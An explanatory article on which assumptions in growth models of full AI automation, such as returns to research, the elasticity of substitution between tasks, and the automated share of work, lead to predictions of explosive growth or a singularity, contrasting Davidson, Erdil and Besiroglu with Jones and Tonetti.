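# Which assumptions make economic models of full AI automation predict explosive growth

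## Growth models, research and what counts as explosive growth

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year. In the United States, output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* how steady that rate has been. It held through electrification, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Growth theory explains such rates with small sets of equations, and economists have recently used them to ask what would happen if AI, with robots for the physical work, could do everything people do for a living.

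Forecasts of growth under AI automation differ widely. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, judged it plausible, though far from certain, that world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point this century. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulated an economy in which machines steadily take over more work. When automation continued along its historical path, growth reached only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The two models use similar equations, and most of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, how much work machines take over, how well one kind of work can substitute for another, and how much output is reinvested in building more machines.

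The growth rate also matters outside economics. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs the growth that AI might bring against the risk that it causes human extinction, and such a calculation takes a growth rate as an input.

### Output, capital and diminishing returns

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

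Here Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is technology, meaning whatever allows the same machines and workers to produce more. The exponents on K and L add up to one because adding a second identical factory with identical workers doubles output. Nobody has to invent the product again, since any number of factories can use the same blueprint. Doubling technology along with capital and labour therefore more than doubles output, and much of the argument about AI depends on this.

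The exponent α is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. In a competitive market, a firm pays as much for each machine as one extra machine would add to output, and with this formula those payments add up to a fraction α of income. Economists can therefore get α from the national accounts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts today's labour share at 60 percent, which makes α equal to 0.4. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses a capital share of 33 percent. The examples below use 0.4.

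If only the number of machines increases, doubling capital multiplies output by 2^0.4 = 1.32. Ten times the capital gives 2.5 times the output, and a hundred times gives only 6.3. Davidson's intuitive explanation is that, with a fixed workforce, everyone is eventually fully occupied running the machines that already exist.

This is why saving and investing alone cannot keep an economy growing. If people invest a fraction s of output in new capital each year, capital grows at the rate s × Y/K, minus the fraction that wears out. In an economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output and has capital worth three years of output, capital initially grows by 6.7 percent a year before wear. But output rises more slowly than capital, so Y/K and the growth rate fall. If 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, growth stops once capital is about 60 percent larger and output is about a fifth larger.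 With a higher s, capital and output would reach higher levels, but growth would still stop.

Any further growth has to come from more labour or better technology. Capital is an *accumulable* input, meaning that an economy can increase it by spending output on it. Labour used to be accumulable too, since more food allowed more people. Davidson dates the end of that link in the leading economies to about 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

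### Where technology comes from

The simplest growth models assume that A rises at a steady rate and leave it there. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research produces the rise, and ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the central equation, leaving out constants, as

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

The left side is the amount of new technology produced per year, and R is research input, which can be thought of for now as the number of researchers. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries made in a year. If it is 0.5, some researchers chase the same ideas, and doubling the discoveries takes four times as many researchers. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ is positive, old discoveries help with new ones, as better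 microscopes help biologists. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes more research than the last. Jones requires φ to be less than 1.

What matters for growth is the *percentage* rise in A, so divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Research input pushes the rate up and the level of technology already reached drags it down. Economists look for a path of balanced growth, on which output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the top and the bottom of that fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at 1−φ times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

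growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/(1−φ)

The number r is the returns to research. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a value of 0.32 from earlier measurements for the US economy. At that value, 1 percent more research input eventually makes technology 0.32 percent better, so if research input grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year. Other estimates of r differ, some widely.

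Output per worker grows somewhat faster than technology, because better technology raises output and some of the extra output is invested in capital. On a balanced path, capital grows as fast as output, and the production function then implies that output per worker grows at technology's growth rate divided by 1−α. With α at 0.4, this is 1.3/0.6, or about 2.2 percent a year, close to the rate the United States has had.

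A one-time increase in research raises growth only temporarily. If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then resumes its 4 percent annual growth, technological progress doubles at once, from 1.3 to 2.6 percent a year (with λ equal to 1). Growth then slows as the denominator catches up. Jones derives a formula for the speed of this return, which implies that half of the extra growth is gone after about ten years. In the end, technology is about 25 percent above its old path (2^0.32 = 1.25) and grows at its old rate. In this model, AI therefore raises growth permanently only if it makes research input grow faster year after year.

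Computer chips are a clear example of this drag. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. The same logic casts some doubt on whether the 2 percent trend will continue. Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, the one source in the model that could continue indefinitely. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of workers in research, none of which can continue forever. Without AI or some other new source of research effort, the model suggests that growth will slow.

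### Tasks, and how well they replace each other

The production function above treats labour as a single input, which is awkward for studying AI because machines take over work piece by piece. A task-based model splits production into many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history (examples from Korinek and colleagues). Either people or machines can do a given task, and firms pick whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when it switches from people to machines. The automated share f is the fraction of today's human tasks that have switched, and full automation means f = 1.

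How much a given f does for output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take a clinic with two tasks, reading scans and treating patients, and call the amounts x and y. Give them equal weight, and output is

Y = [½ x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Both amounts and output start at 1. Machines then take over reading the scans, so f is one half, and they read ten times as many, a hundred times as many, or any other multiple. People keep treating patients at the old pace.

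| σ | Output with 10 times the scans | With 100 times | With unlimited scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, the clinic can at most double its output, however good the machines get. The first tenfold improvement brings most of that gain, and the next tenfold adds very little. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve slowly, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit total output. When σ is 1 or above, enough scans can make up for any shortage of treatment. That seems unrealistic for a clinic but may be less so for an economy in which customers can buy other things.

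The example leaves out that people who used to read scans can move to treating patients. If half the staff read scans before, treatment doubles, and the ceiling in the second row rises from 2 to 4. This gain happens only once, and the new ceiling is also fixed.

Full automation removes the ceiling on output. If machines do both tasks and the amount of each rises tenfold, output rises tenfold whatever σ is. σ therefore matters far more while people still do some of the tasks than once machines do them all.

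The formula Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α) is a case of σ = 1, with capital and labour in place of the two tasks. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence to mean that the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole is 1 or lower today. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that production currently needs both machines and people, but they disagree about how long this will last.

### Three meanings of "explosive"

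Authors use the word "explosive" for at least three kinds of growth, and a model can produce one of them without the others.

The first is a high but constant growth rate. An economy growing by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. At 20 percent it doubles in under four years, and at 30 percent in under three. Growth at these higher rates is still exponential, but the curve is steeper.

In the second kind, the growth rate never stops rising, but output stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. This kind of growth is usually called a "Type I growth explosion", after Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

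The third kind, Type II, is a finite-time singularity, in which the growth rate rises so fast with output that the equations give infinite output at a definite date. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output and starts at 3 percent a year. After 30 years, output has grown tenfold and the growth rate is 30 percent. Output becomes infinite three years and four months later. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a singularity date is best read as a sign that growth becomes extremely fast before then and that something missing from the equations, such as land or energy, must eventually limit growth.

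Two papers that disagree about whether AI makes growth "explosive" may mean different things by the word, so it helps to compare their definitions first. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5 percent in 2075. In their other simulation, which makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. A simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) produces a singularity within six years. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15 percent a year in 2030, although their model cannot produce a singularity.

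Here, explosive growth means growth of world output of at least 30 percent a year. This threshold is a fairly recent convention. Davidson used it in 2021 to test a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. The threshold also fits a historical pattern. In the long-run data that Davidson cites, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so 30 percent would be the next tenfold step. The early figures are very uncertain, however, and three data points are weak evidence that the pattern will continue.

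Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition by requiring world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This rules out recoveries from disaster. If a war halved output and it then grew by 40 percent, the world would still be poorer than before the war. They again justify the threshold by the factor of ten, which they compare to the acceleration of the Industrial Revolution. Nothing in the equations changes at 30 percent. World output growing by 25 percent a year would double in a little over three years but would not count as explosive growth.

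## The case that automating labour makes growth explosive

In standard growth models, an economy can spend output on more machines but not on more workers, since families no longer have more children as they grow richer. The argument for explosive growth changes only this assumption. If AI can do human work, firms can buy more labour in the form of chips and robots, and some of that labour can do research. The research improves technology, which raises output, and the extra output pays for more labour.

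### Labour that an economy can buy

Davidson asks the reader to imagine that Google announces a robot tomorrow that can do any task a human worker can, at lower cost. The workforce would then consist of people and robots. The number of people would still depend on how many children families want, but the number of robots would grow with investment, like any other capital, so labour could once again be accumulated.

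While population still rose with output, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. World growth sped up for thousands of years under those conditions and stopped speeding up soon after the link between output and population broke. Robots would take the place of the additional people that rising output no longer brings, so by default Davidson expects growth to accelerate again.

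The evidence that this loop drove the earlier acceleration is decent but thin. Davidson draws on a model by David Roodman in which population, capital and technology all rise with output. The model fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE, and its median forecast for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson does not accept that forecast, because the model assumes that richer societies still have more children, which also makes it overestimate growth since 1960. It also underestimates how quickly growth picked up around the Industrial Revolution, which looks more like a single jump than a smooth acceleration. Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that developed in isolation supports the loop. Ranking the regions from most to least populous in 10,000 BCE gives the same order as ranking them from most to least technologically advanced in 1500. But five regions is a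 small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

Davidson's checks of several growth models suggest that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because population stopped rising with output, rather than because research ran into steeper diminishing returns. If diminishing returns were the reason, robots would help less. In the models, growth would have kept accelerating throughout the century if population had kept rising with output, even with the diminishing returns that economists have measured. Without that population link, the acceleration ends even if diminishing returns are much milder. These results are about models, and Davidson leaves some room for the other explanation.

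The case does not depend on ancient history. Other models, built to explain growth since 1900, also produce faster growth once capital can do the work of people. In Davidson's example, extra laptops become useless once there is nobody left to use them, but an AI system replaces both the laptop and its user.

### Increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu express the argument in a short formula for an economy with full automation. Labour drops out of the production function as a separate input, which leaves

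Y = A × K^b

K now includes the AI workers, and b is the exponent on capital. Machines also do all the research.

Suppose capital rises by 1 percent. Output rises by b percent directly. Research input also rises by 1 percent, which eventually makes technology r percent better and adds another r percent to output. If b + r is greater than 1, output has risen by more than capital did. Investing the same fraction of output then raises capital by more than 1 percent in the next round, and each percentage increase is larger than the one before. Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

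If a second set of identical factories doubles output, b is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their conclusion does not require b to be 1. With r at 0.32, growth is still explosive with b as low as 0.68. At that value, doubling every machine in the world would multiply output by only 1.6, perhaps because land or minerals are scarce.

Ideas get harder to find in this calculation. If λ is 1, an r of 0.32 means that φ is about −2.1, so each time technology doubles, the next percentage point of progress takes about nine times as much research. Growth accelerates anyway, because the supply of machine researchers grows faster than research gets harder. The fact that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't refute the argument by itself. A critic has to show that r is much lower than 0.32, or that it would fall as research expands.

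Erdil and Besiroglu call the argument moderately strong. One reason to trust the underlying theory is that it explains why sustained growth has never been much faster than the fastest population growth, about 3 percent a year. They concede that economists who see institutions as the deeper cause of growth have less reason to expect a larger workforce alone to make growth explosive.

### The feedback condition, step by step

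In theory, growth can explode without full automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones derived the condition under which this happens in an economy where machines do a fixed share of the tasks in production and a fixed share in research.

Their starting point is a task-based model by Joseph Zeira. Output is the product of the amounts of many tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. Collecting the machine tasks and the human tasks gives back the familiar K^α × L^(1−α), so, as Aghion and colleagues note, α measures the weight of the tasks that machines already do. If machines take over a fraction f of the remaining tasks, the exponent on capital rises from α to

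b = α + f × (1−α)

If α is 0.4 and half of the human tasks are automated, b is 0.7. Similarly, if machines do a fraction f of research tasks, 1 percent more machines gives f percent more research input. The derivation leaves out the equipment that researchers already use and holds the numbers of workers and human researchers constant, so any acceleration must come from the machines.

Now suppose that technology improves by 1 percent and stays there. Output rises by 1 percent, and investment rises with it, so capital starts to grow. Each extra percent of capital adds another b percent to output. The process ends when capital has risen by as much as output. Call that common rise x percent. Then x = 1 + b × x, so

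effect of ideas on capital = 1/(1−b)

The return effect is simpler. One percent more capital raises research input by f percent, and technology eventually improves by r times that amount:

effect of capital on ideas = r × f(research)

The feedback strength is the product of the two effects. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, states the condition in terms of this same product: a singularity occurs if it is above 1. Since 1−b equals (1−α) × (1−f(production)), it comes to

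feedback strength = r × f(research) / [(1−α) × (1−f(production))]

The table gives its value when machines take over the same share of tasks in production and research, with r = 0.32 and α = 0.4.

| Automated share f | Rise in capital from 1% better technology | Rise in technology from 1% more capital | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.2% | 0.08% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.16% | 0.53 |
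| 65% | 4.8% | 0.21% | 0.99 |
| 80% | 8.3% | 0.26% | 2.1 |

At 50 percent automation, a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of 0.53 percent, then 0.28 percent, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.1 percent. At 80 percent automation, the same 1 percent improvement leads to a further 2.1 percent, then 4.5 percent, and the improvements keep getting larger.

Setting the feedback strength above 1 and rearranging gives a more convenient form:

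f(production) + f(research) × r/(1−α) > 1

The left side is the percentage by which output eventually rises if the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent, once technology has improved and ordinary capital has caught up. It is a second measure of feedback strength. The two measures generally give different numbers, but they pass 1 at the same point. All feedback strengths from here on are sums of this kind, because further research fields are easy to add.

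With r at 0.32 and a labour share (1−α) of 0.6, r/(1−α) is 0.53. If f, the share of human tasks that machines take over, is the same everywhere, the condition becomes 1.53 × f > 1, so f must exceed about 65 percent.

Automating production strengthens the feedback more than automating research does. Automating all research but no production gives a feedback strength of only 0.53, so growth does not explode. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research alone might not transform growth, whereas fully automating production would raise it dramatically. Automating all production but no research gives a feedback strength of exactly 1, the threshold at which capital alone can sustain growth. Automating any research as well pushes the economy past that threshold. If machines did all the research, they would need to take over only 47 percent of production to reach it.

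### Why the result is a singularity

A self-amplifying loop could make growth accelerate forever while output stayed finite at every date, so a proof is needed to show that it instead produces a finite-time singularity. The proof that Aghion and colleagues published contains an error. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, which left the condition for a singularity unchanged. In December 2025, Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, which found a more elegant proof.

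The proof begins with the equations for capital and technology. Without constants and without wear on the machines, they are

dK/dt = A × K^b

dA/dt = K^(λf) × A^φ

where f is the automated share of research. Capital and technology each appear on both sides of their own equation, which hides the interaction between them. The trick is to track u = K^(1−b) and v = A^(1−φ) instead. The terms K^b and A^φ then cancel, leaving

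du/dt = v^n, with n = 1/(1−φ)

dv/dt = u^m, with m = λf/(1−b)

Now u and v each grow only because of the other. The product m × n equals r × f/(1−b), the first form of the feedback strength.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that u^(m+1) eventually rises in proportion to v^(n+1). Substituting this into the second equation leaves a single variable:

dv/dt = v^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

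Algebra shows that η is above 1 exactly when m × n is above 1. If η is 1, v grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If η is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. For any η above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time.

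The threshold stays at 1 even though machines wear out, because wear subtracts only an amount proportional to u, and the feedback outgrows that amount once the economy is large enough.

### Software and chips

In the model so far, a thousand dollars always buys the same number of AI workers. This is unrealistic, because chips do more calculations per dollar every year and better software gets more work out of each chip. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. If AI workers do some of the research behind such improvements, their work increases the number of AI workers.

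In the paper behind the column, Davidson and colleagues therefore separate software research and hardware research, meaning research on computer chips, from general research on everything else. Growth explodes when

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general research) + f(production) > 1

The last two terms are the condition for one research sector. The first two work the same way, each weighted by the returns to research in its field. Software's weight of 1 means that doubling research input eventually doubles the work each chip can do, while hardware's weight of 5 means that doubling research input eventually gives chips 32 times the performance per dollar. General research must first raise the output of the whole economy, which can then pay for more AI workers, whereas better chips and software enlarge the AI workforce directly.

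The weight of 5 is consistent with diminishing returns in chip research. Each doubling takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but chips improved something like a millionfold as the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, and 18^5 is between one and two million.

| Where machines take over tasks | Sum of the weights | Share they must take over |
|---|---|---|
| General research and production | 1.53 | 65% |
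| All four sectors | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 5 | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 | about 100% |

The threshold for the whole economy is thus 13 percent, down from 65. Most of the fall comes from hardware research, which lowers the threshold to 15 percent when it alone is added to the one-sector model. Adding only software research lowers it to 40 percent. The low threshold therefore depends heavily on the hardware weight, which is estimated from the history of one industry. If that weight were 2.5, the threshold would be 20 percent, and if it were 1, the threshold would be 28 percent. Even with a large error in the weight, then, the threshold would be far below 65 percent.

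In their column, Davidson and colleagues mistakenly write that automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in goods production. In the condition, it counts five times as much. Ten is roughly the weight of hardware research relative to general research. Using a weight of 10 would also put the threshold at 8 percent, which contradicts the 13 percent given in the same column.

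Software research alone is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error in its weight could change the outcome. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives a similar estimate in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It puts the chance that the software loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for the loop through better chip technology and about 80 percent for the loop through producing more chips. These are judgments about AI progress, which could speed up without the rest of the economy following.

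All these thresholds treat f as fixed, which is conservative in one respect, because better AI can also do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power from the share of research tasks it can do at all. It treats both as parts of the loop, while a condition with a fixed f includes only the first.

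The same paper also questions whether AI researchers can be added up as if they were interchangeable. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace a few excellent ones, counting AI workers overstates research input, and early automation adds less than the condition implies.

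The 13 percent figure comes from a model and is not a measured property of the economy. Davidson and colleagues, who produced it, describe their result as "a statement about possibility". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies a related model, lists estimating the acceleration condition with economic feedback as future work.

### The assumption about substitution

All the thresholds above are based on the assumption that σ is 1, which means that more of one task can always make up for too little of another. This assumption is easy to miss because it is built into Zeira's model, in which output is a product of powers. Lower thresholds depend more heavily on it.

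Suppose machines take over 13 percent of production tasks and people continue with the other 87 percent at their old pace. If σ is 1, output rises 2.5-fold when the machines do a thousand times as much of their tasks as before, and sixfold when they do a million times as much, with no upper limit. If σ is 0.5, output can't rise by more than 15 percent, however much the machines do. A runaway loop is hard to imagine in such an economy unless machines keep taking over new tasks.

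When people still do some of the tasks, each additional AI worker adds less to output than the last, and the feedback loop driving growth weakens. Davidson and colleagues call such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI, but argue that automating more tasks fast enough can offset them.

History also gives some reason to doubt the assumption. In Zeira's model, automation raises both the capital share and the growth rate. Yet Aghion and colleagues note that the two stayed fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, even though machines have taken over an enormous amount of work since 1900. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people may have invented new tasks as quickly as machines took over old ones. A σ below 1 could also explain the stability. Davidson replies that AI would have to automate work much faster and more widely than earlier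 machines did. This is a fair answer for full automation, where σ hardly matters, but a much weaker one for an economy that has automated only 13 percent of tasks.

### Do the models prove too much?

A model that predicts infinite output must be wrong somewhere, and some critics conclude that its forecast of 30 percent growth deserves no more trust. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Samuel Hammond calls explosive growth a trivial consequence of the assumptions. Growth fades out if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above 1. He argues that anyone who assumes machines can replace all labour has therefore assumed the conclusion.

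Davidson replies that every model works only within limits. These models will fail when the economy runs into physical constraints, before output becomes infinite, but they may still describe growth until then. Davidson adds that some models produce explosive growth without a singularity. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do all production while technology improves at its own steady pace. The growth rate then rises without limit, but output is finite at every date.

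Explosive growth is also a less fragile prediction than it seems. In models where the economy's own activity produces technology, exactly steady growth usually requires some parameter to have one exact value. Explosive growth requires only that the feedback strength exceed 1, and full automation in the one-sector model raises it to 1.53, well above that threshold.

Hammond has a better point, which is that increasing returns in one business may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza do little for hamburgers. In some growth models, research spreads over more products as the economy expands, and the increasing returns disappear from the total. Davidson examined one such model, by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms absorb just enough research to keep growth steady. It implies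 that the number of firms grows faster than the population. It also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity, so this model doesn't rule out infinite output either. Davidson finds these implications implausible, but still raised the probability of steady growth slightly because of the model.

The reply that the models describe a limited period works only if the limits take effect after growth has reached 30 percent a year, and nothing in the equations guarantees that. Building chip factories, mining materials, running physical experiments and getting permits all take time. Davidson gives some reasons to think 30 percent is possible. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, individual businesses can grow by 30 percent a year, and populations of bacteria can double in ten minutes. None of these is a whole economy at the technological frontier,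 and China could copy what others had already invented. Davidson puts the chance that some such bottleneck prevents 30 percent growth below one half, but reports having spent very little time on the question.

The advocates' overall probabilities are moderate. Davidson gives sufficiently advanced AI at least a 30 percent chance of arriving this century, and the robot scenario at least a one in three chance of producing explosive growth. The combined probability is a little over 10 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more conservative. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes, so it is weak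 evidence of what they would say about full automation.

### Dates and growth rates

The feedback condition determines whether growth eventually becomes explosive, but not when that happens or how fast the economy grows each year. The reinvestment rate s does not appear in the condition. In the proof, s affects only the constants in front of the equations, as do the number of workers and the number of human researchers. An economy that invests 5 percent of its output therefore has the same threshold as one that invests 40 percent, though the second would reach high growth much sooner.

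Passing the 13 percent threshold also may not change much at first. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks already doubles the steady growth rate, so a good part of the acceleration comes before the threshold. Just above it, growth may take many decades to become explosive. Their simulation of a singularity within six years assumes a much stronger case, with full automation of software research, 5 percent automation elsewhere, and a feedback strength of 1.33.

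Two economies that both end in a singularity can reach explosive growth centuries apart. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output, growth of 3 percent a year becomes 30 percent within 30 years. If the rate instead rises by only 3.5 percent of its current value each time output doubles, growth is still about 3.5 percent a year after a century and takes about 600 years to reach 30 percent.

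## The case that tasks left to people keep growth slow

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, accept most of the argument for explosive growth. In their model, machines help with research, research improves the machines, and this loop accelerates growth. But growth takes decades to rise noticeably, because they set σ at 0.3 instead of 1. At that value every task is essential, and people still do some of them.

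In Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of economic development, one bad part can ruin a product, however good the other parts are. The theory was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Jones applies the same reasoning to computers. People with a desktop computer now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

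### The gain from doing some tasks infinitely well

Suppose that machines could do a certain group of tasks in unlimited amounts, at no cost, while everything else stayed the same. When σ is below 1, the formula for output can be written as

Y^(−p) = sum over all tasks of weight × amount^(−p), where p = (1−σ)/σ

At σ = 0.3, p is 2.33. Each task adds a term to the sum that is large when the task is scarce and shrinks to zero as its supply becomes unlimited. Doing a task infinitely well therefore removes only that task's term.

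In a competitive market, a group of tasks makes up the same share of this sum as of total costs. Call that share c. Without the group, 1−c of the sum remains, and solving for Y gives

output after / output before = (1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ))

For the clinic described earlier, where c is one half and σ is 0.5, this gives a ceiling of 2, as before. The table shows the result for other cases.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
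|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of costs | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all costs | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all costs | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The first two rows are Jones and Tonetti's own examples. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent richer at σ = 0.3. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (they report 18). In the published version of his essay on AI and the economy, Jones assumes instead that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary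 by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, again gives a gain of 19 percent, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

These gains happen once. If AI took over all cognitive work gradually over 20 years, a 19 percent gain would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth during that time and nothing afterwards.

The formula, like the clinic example, leaves out that people can move to other work. If all cognitive workers moved into physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, the number of physical workers would double. Under the same assumptions, with σ at 0.3 and capital making up the last third of costs, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, a large but finite gain. The gain depends more on σ than on anything else in the calculation. At σ = 0.75, cognitive automation alone would more than triple output.

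### Bottlenecks inside research

The calculation also holds technology fixed, but the case for explosive growth depends on AI improving technology. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones says AI's influence on research may turn out to be its most important economic effect, since new ideas drive rising living standards. But research consists of tasks too, and some of them may be weak links. In a 2025 paper that Jones and Tonetti cite, Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning about cost shares to the production of ideas.

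If AI does half of all research (measured by cost) infinitely well and σ within research is 0.3, effective research input rises by 35 percent. With returns to research of 0.32, technology eventually becomes about 10 percent better than it would have been otherwise. If AI does 95 percent of research infinitely well, research input rises 3.6-fold and technology becomes about 50 percent better. In both cases, the growth rate rises for a while and then returns to its old level, as it does after any one-time increase in research.

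If σ is 1, as in the conditions for a singularity, infinitely good machines on half of the research tasks would produce infinite research. So even a very capable AI scientist would have quite different effects depending on σ. In Charles Jones's example, a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to keep taking over research tasks like these too.

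The value of σ within research may differ from its value in the rest of the economy. If an AI system can test a thousand hypotheses with little time or money, choosing them badly may matter less. But if each test requires a two-year experiment on patients, being able to generate hypotheses easily helps much less.

### What automation did for growth after 1950

If better machines on the same tasks add so little, 150 years of continued growth needs another explanation. Jones and Tonetti argue that growth has continued because machines have kept moving into new tasks, and they try to measure how much of past growth this explains.

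Their main calculation covers the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. It divides production into a fixed list of tasks, and a new machine counts as a new way of doing an old task. For example, tilling soil is the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. Either people or machines do each task, and a firm switches to machines as soon as they are cheaper.

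At the moment of the switch, the machine costs exactly as much as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives

productivity growth = improvement of people and other sources + capital share × lead of machines

The "lead of machines" is how much faster machines improve than people at the tasks each does, in percentage points per year. The capital share appears because it measures how much of production benefits from that lead. Official statistics show that productivity, the A in the production function, grew by 1.2 percent a year and that the capital share averaged 35 percent. They don't show how much of that growth came from people and how much from machines.

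To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks. No such data existed, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks in a sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. The estimates average 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

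When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks, so output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at their work. In the model, automating 1 percent of human tasks raises measured labour productivity by 1/(1−σ), or 1.43 percent. At 1.7 percent of tasks a year, automation adds 2.4 percent a year to productivity. Measured labour productivity, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, rose by only 2.3 percent a year, so all other sources, including people's own improvement, together contributed about −0.1 percent a year. To explain the observed growth, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

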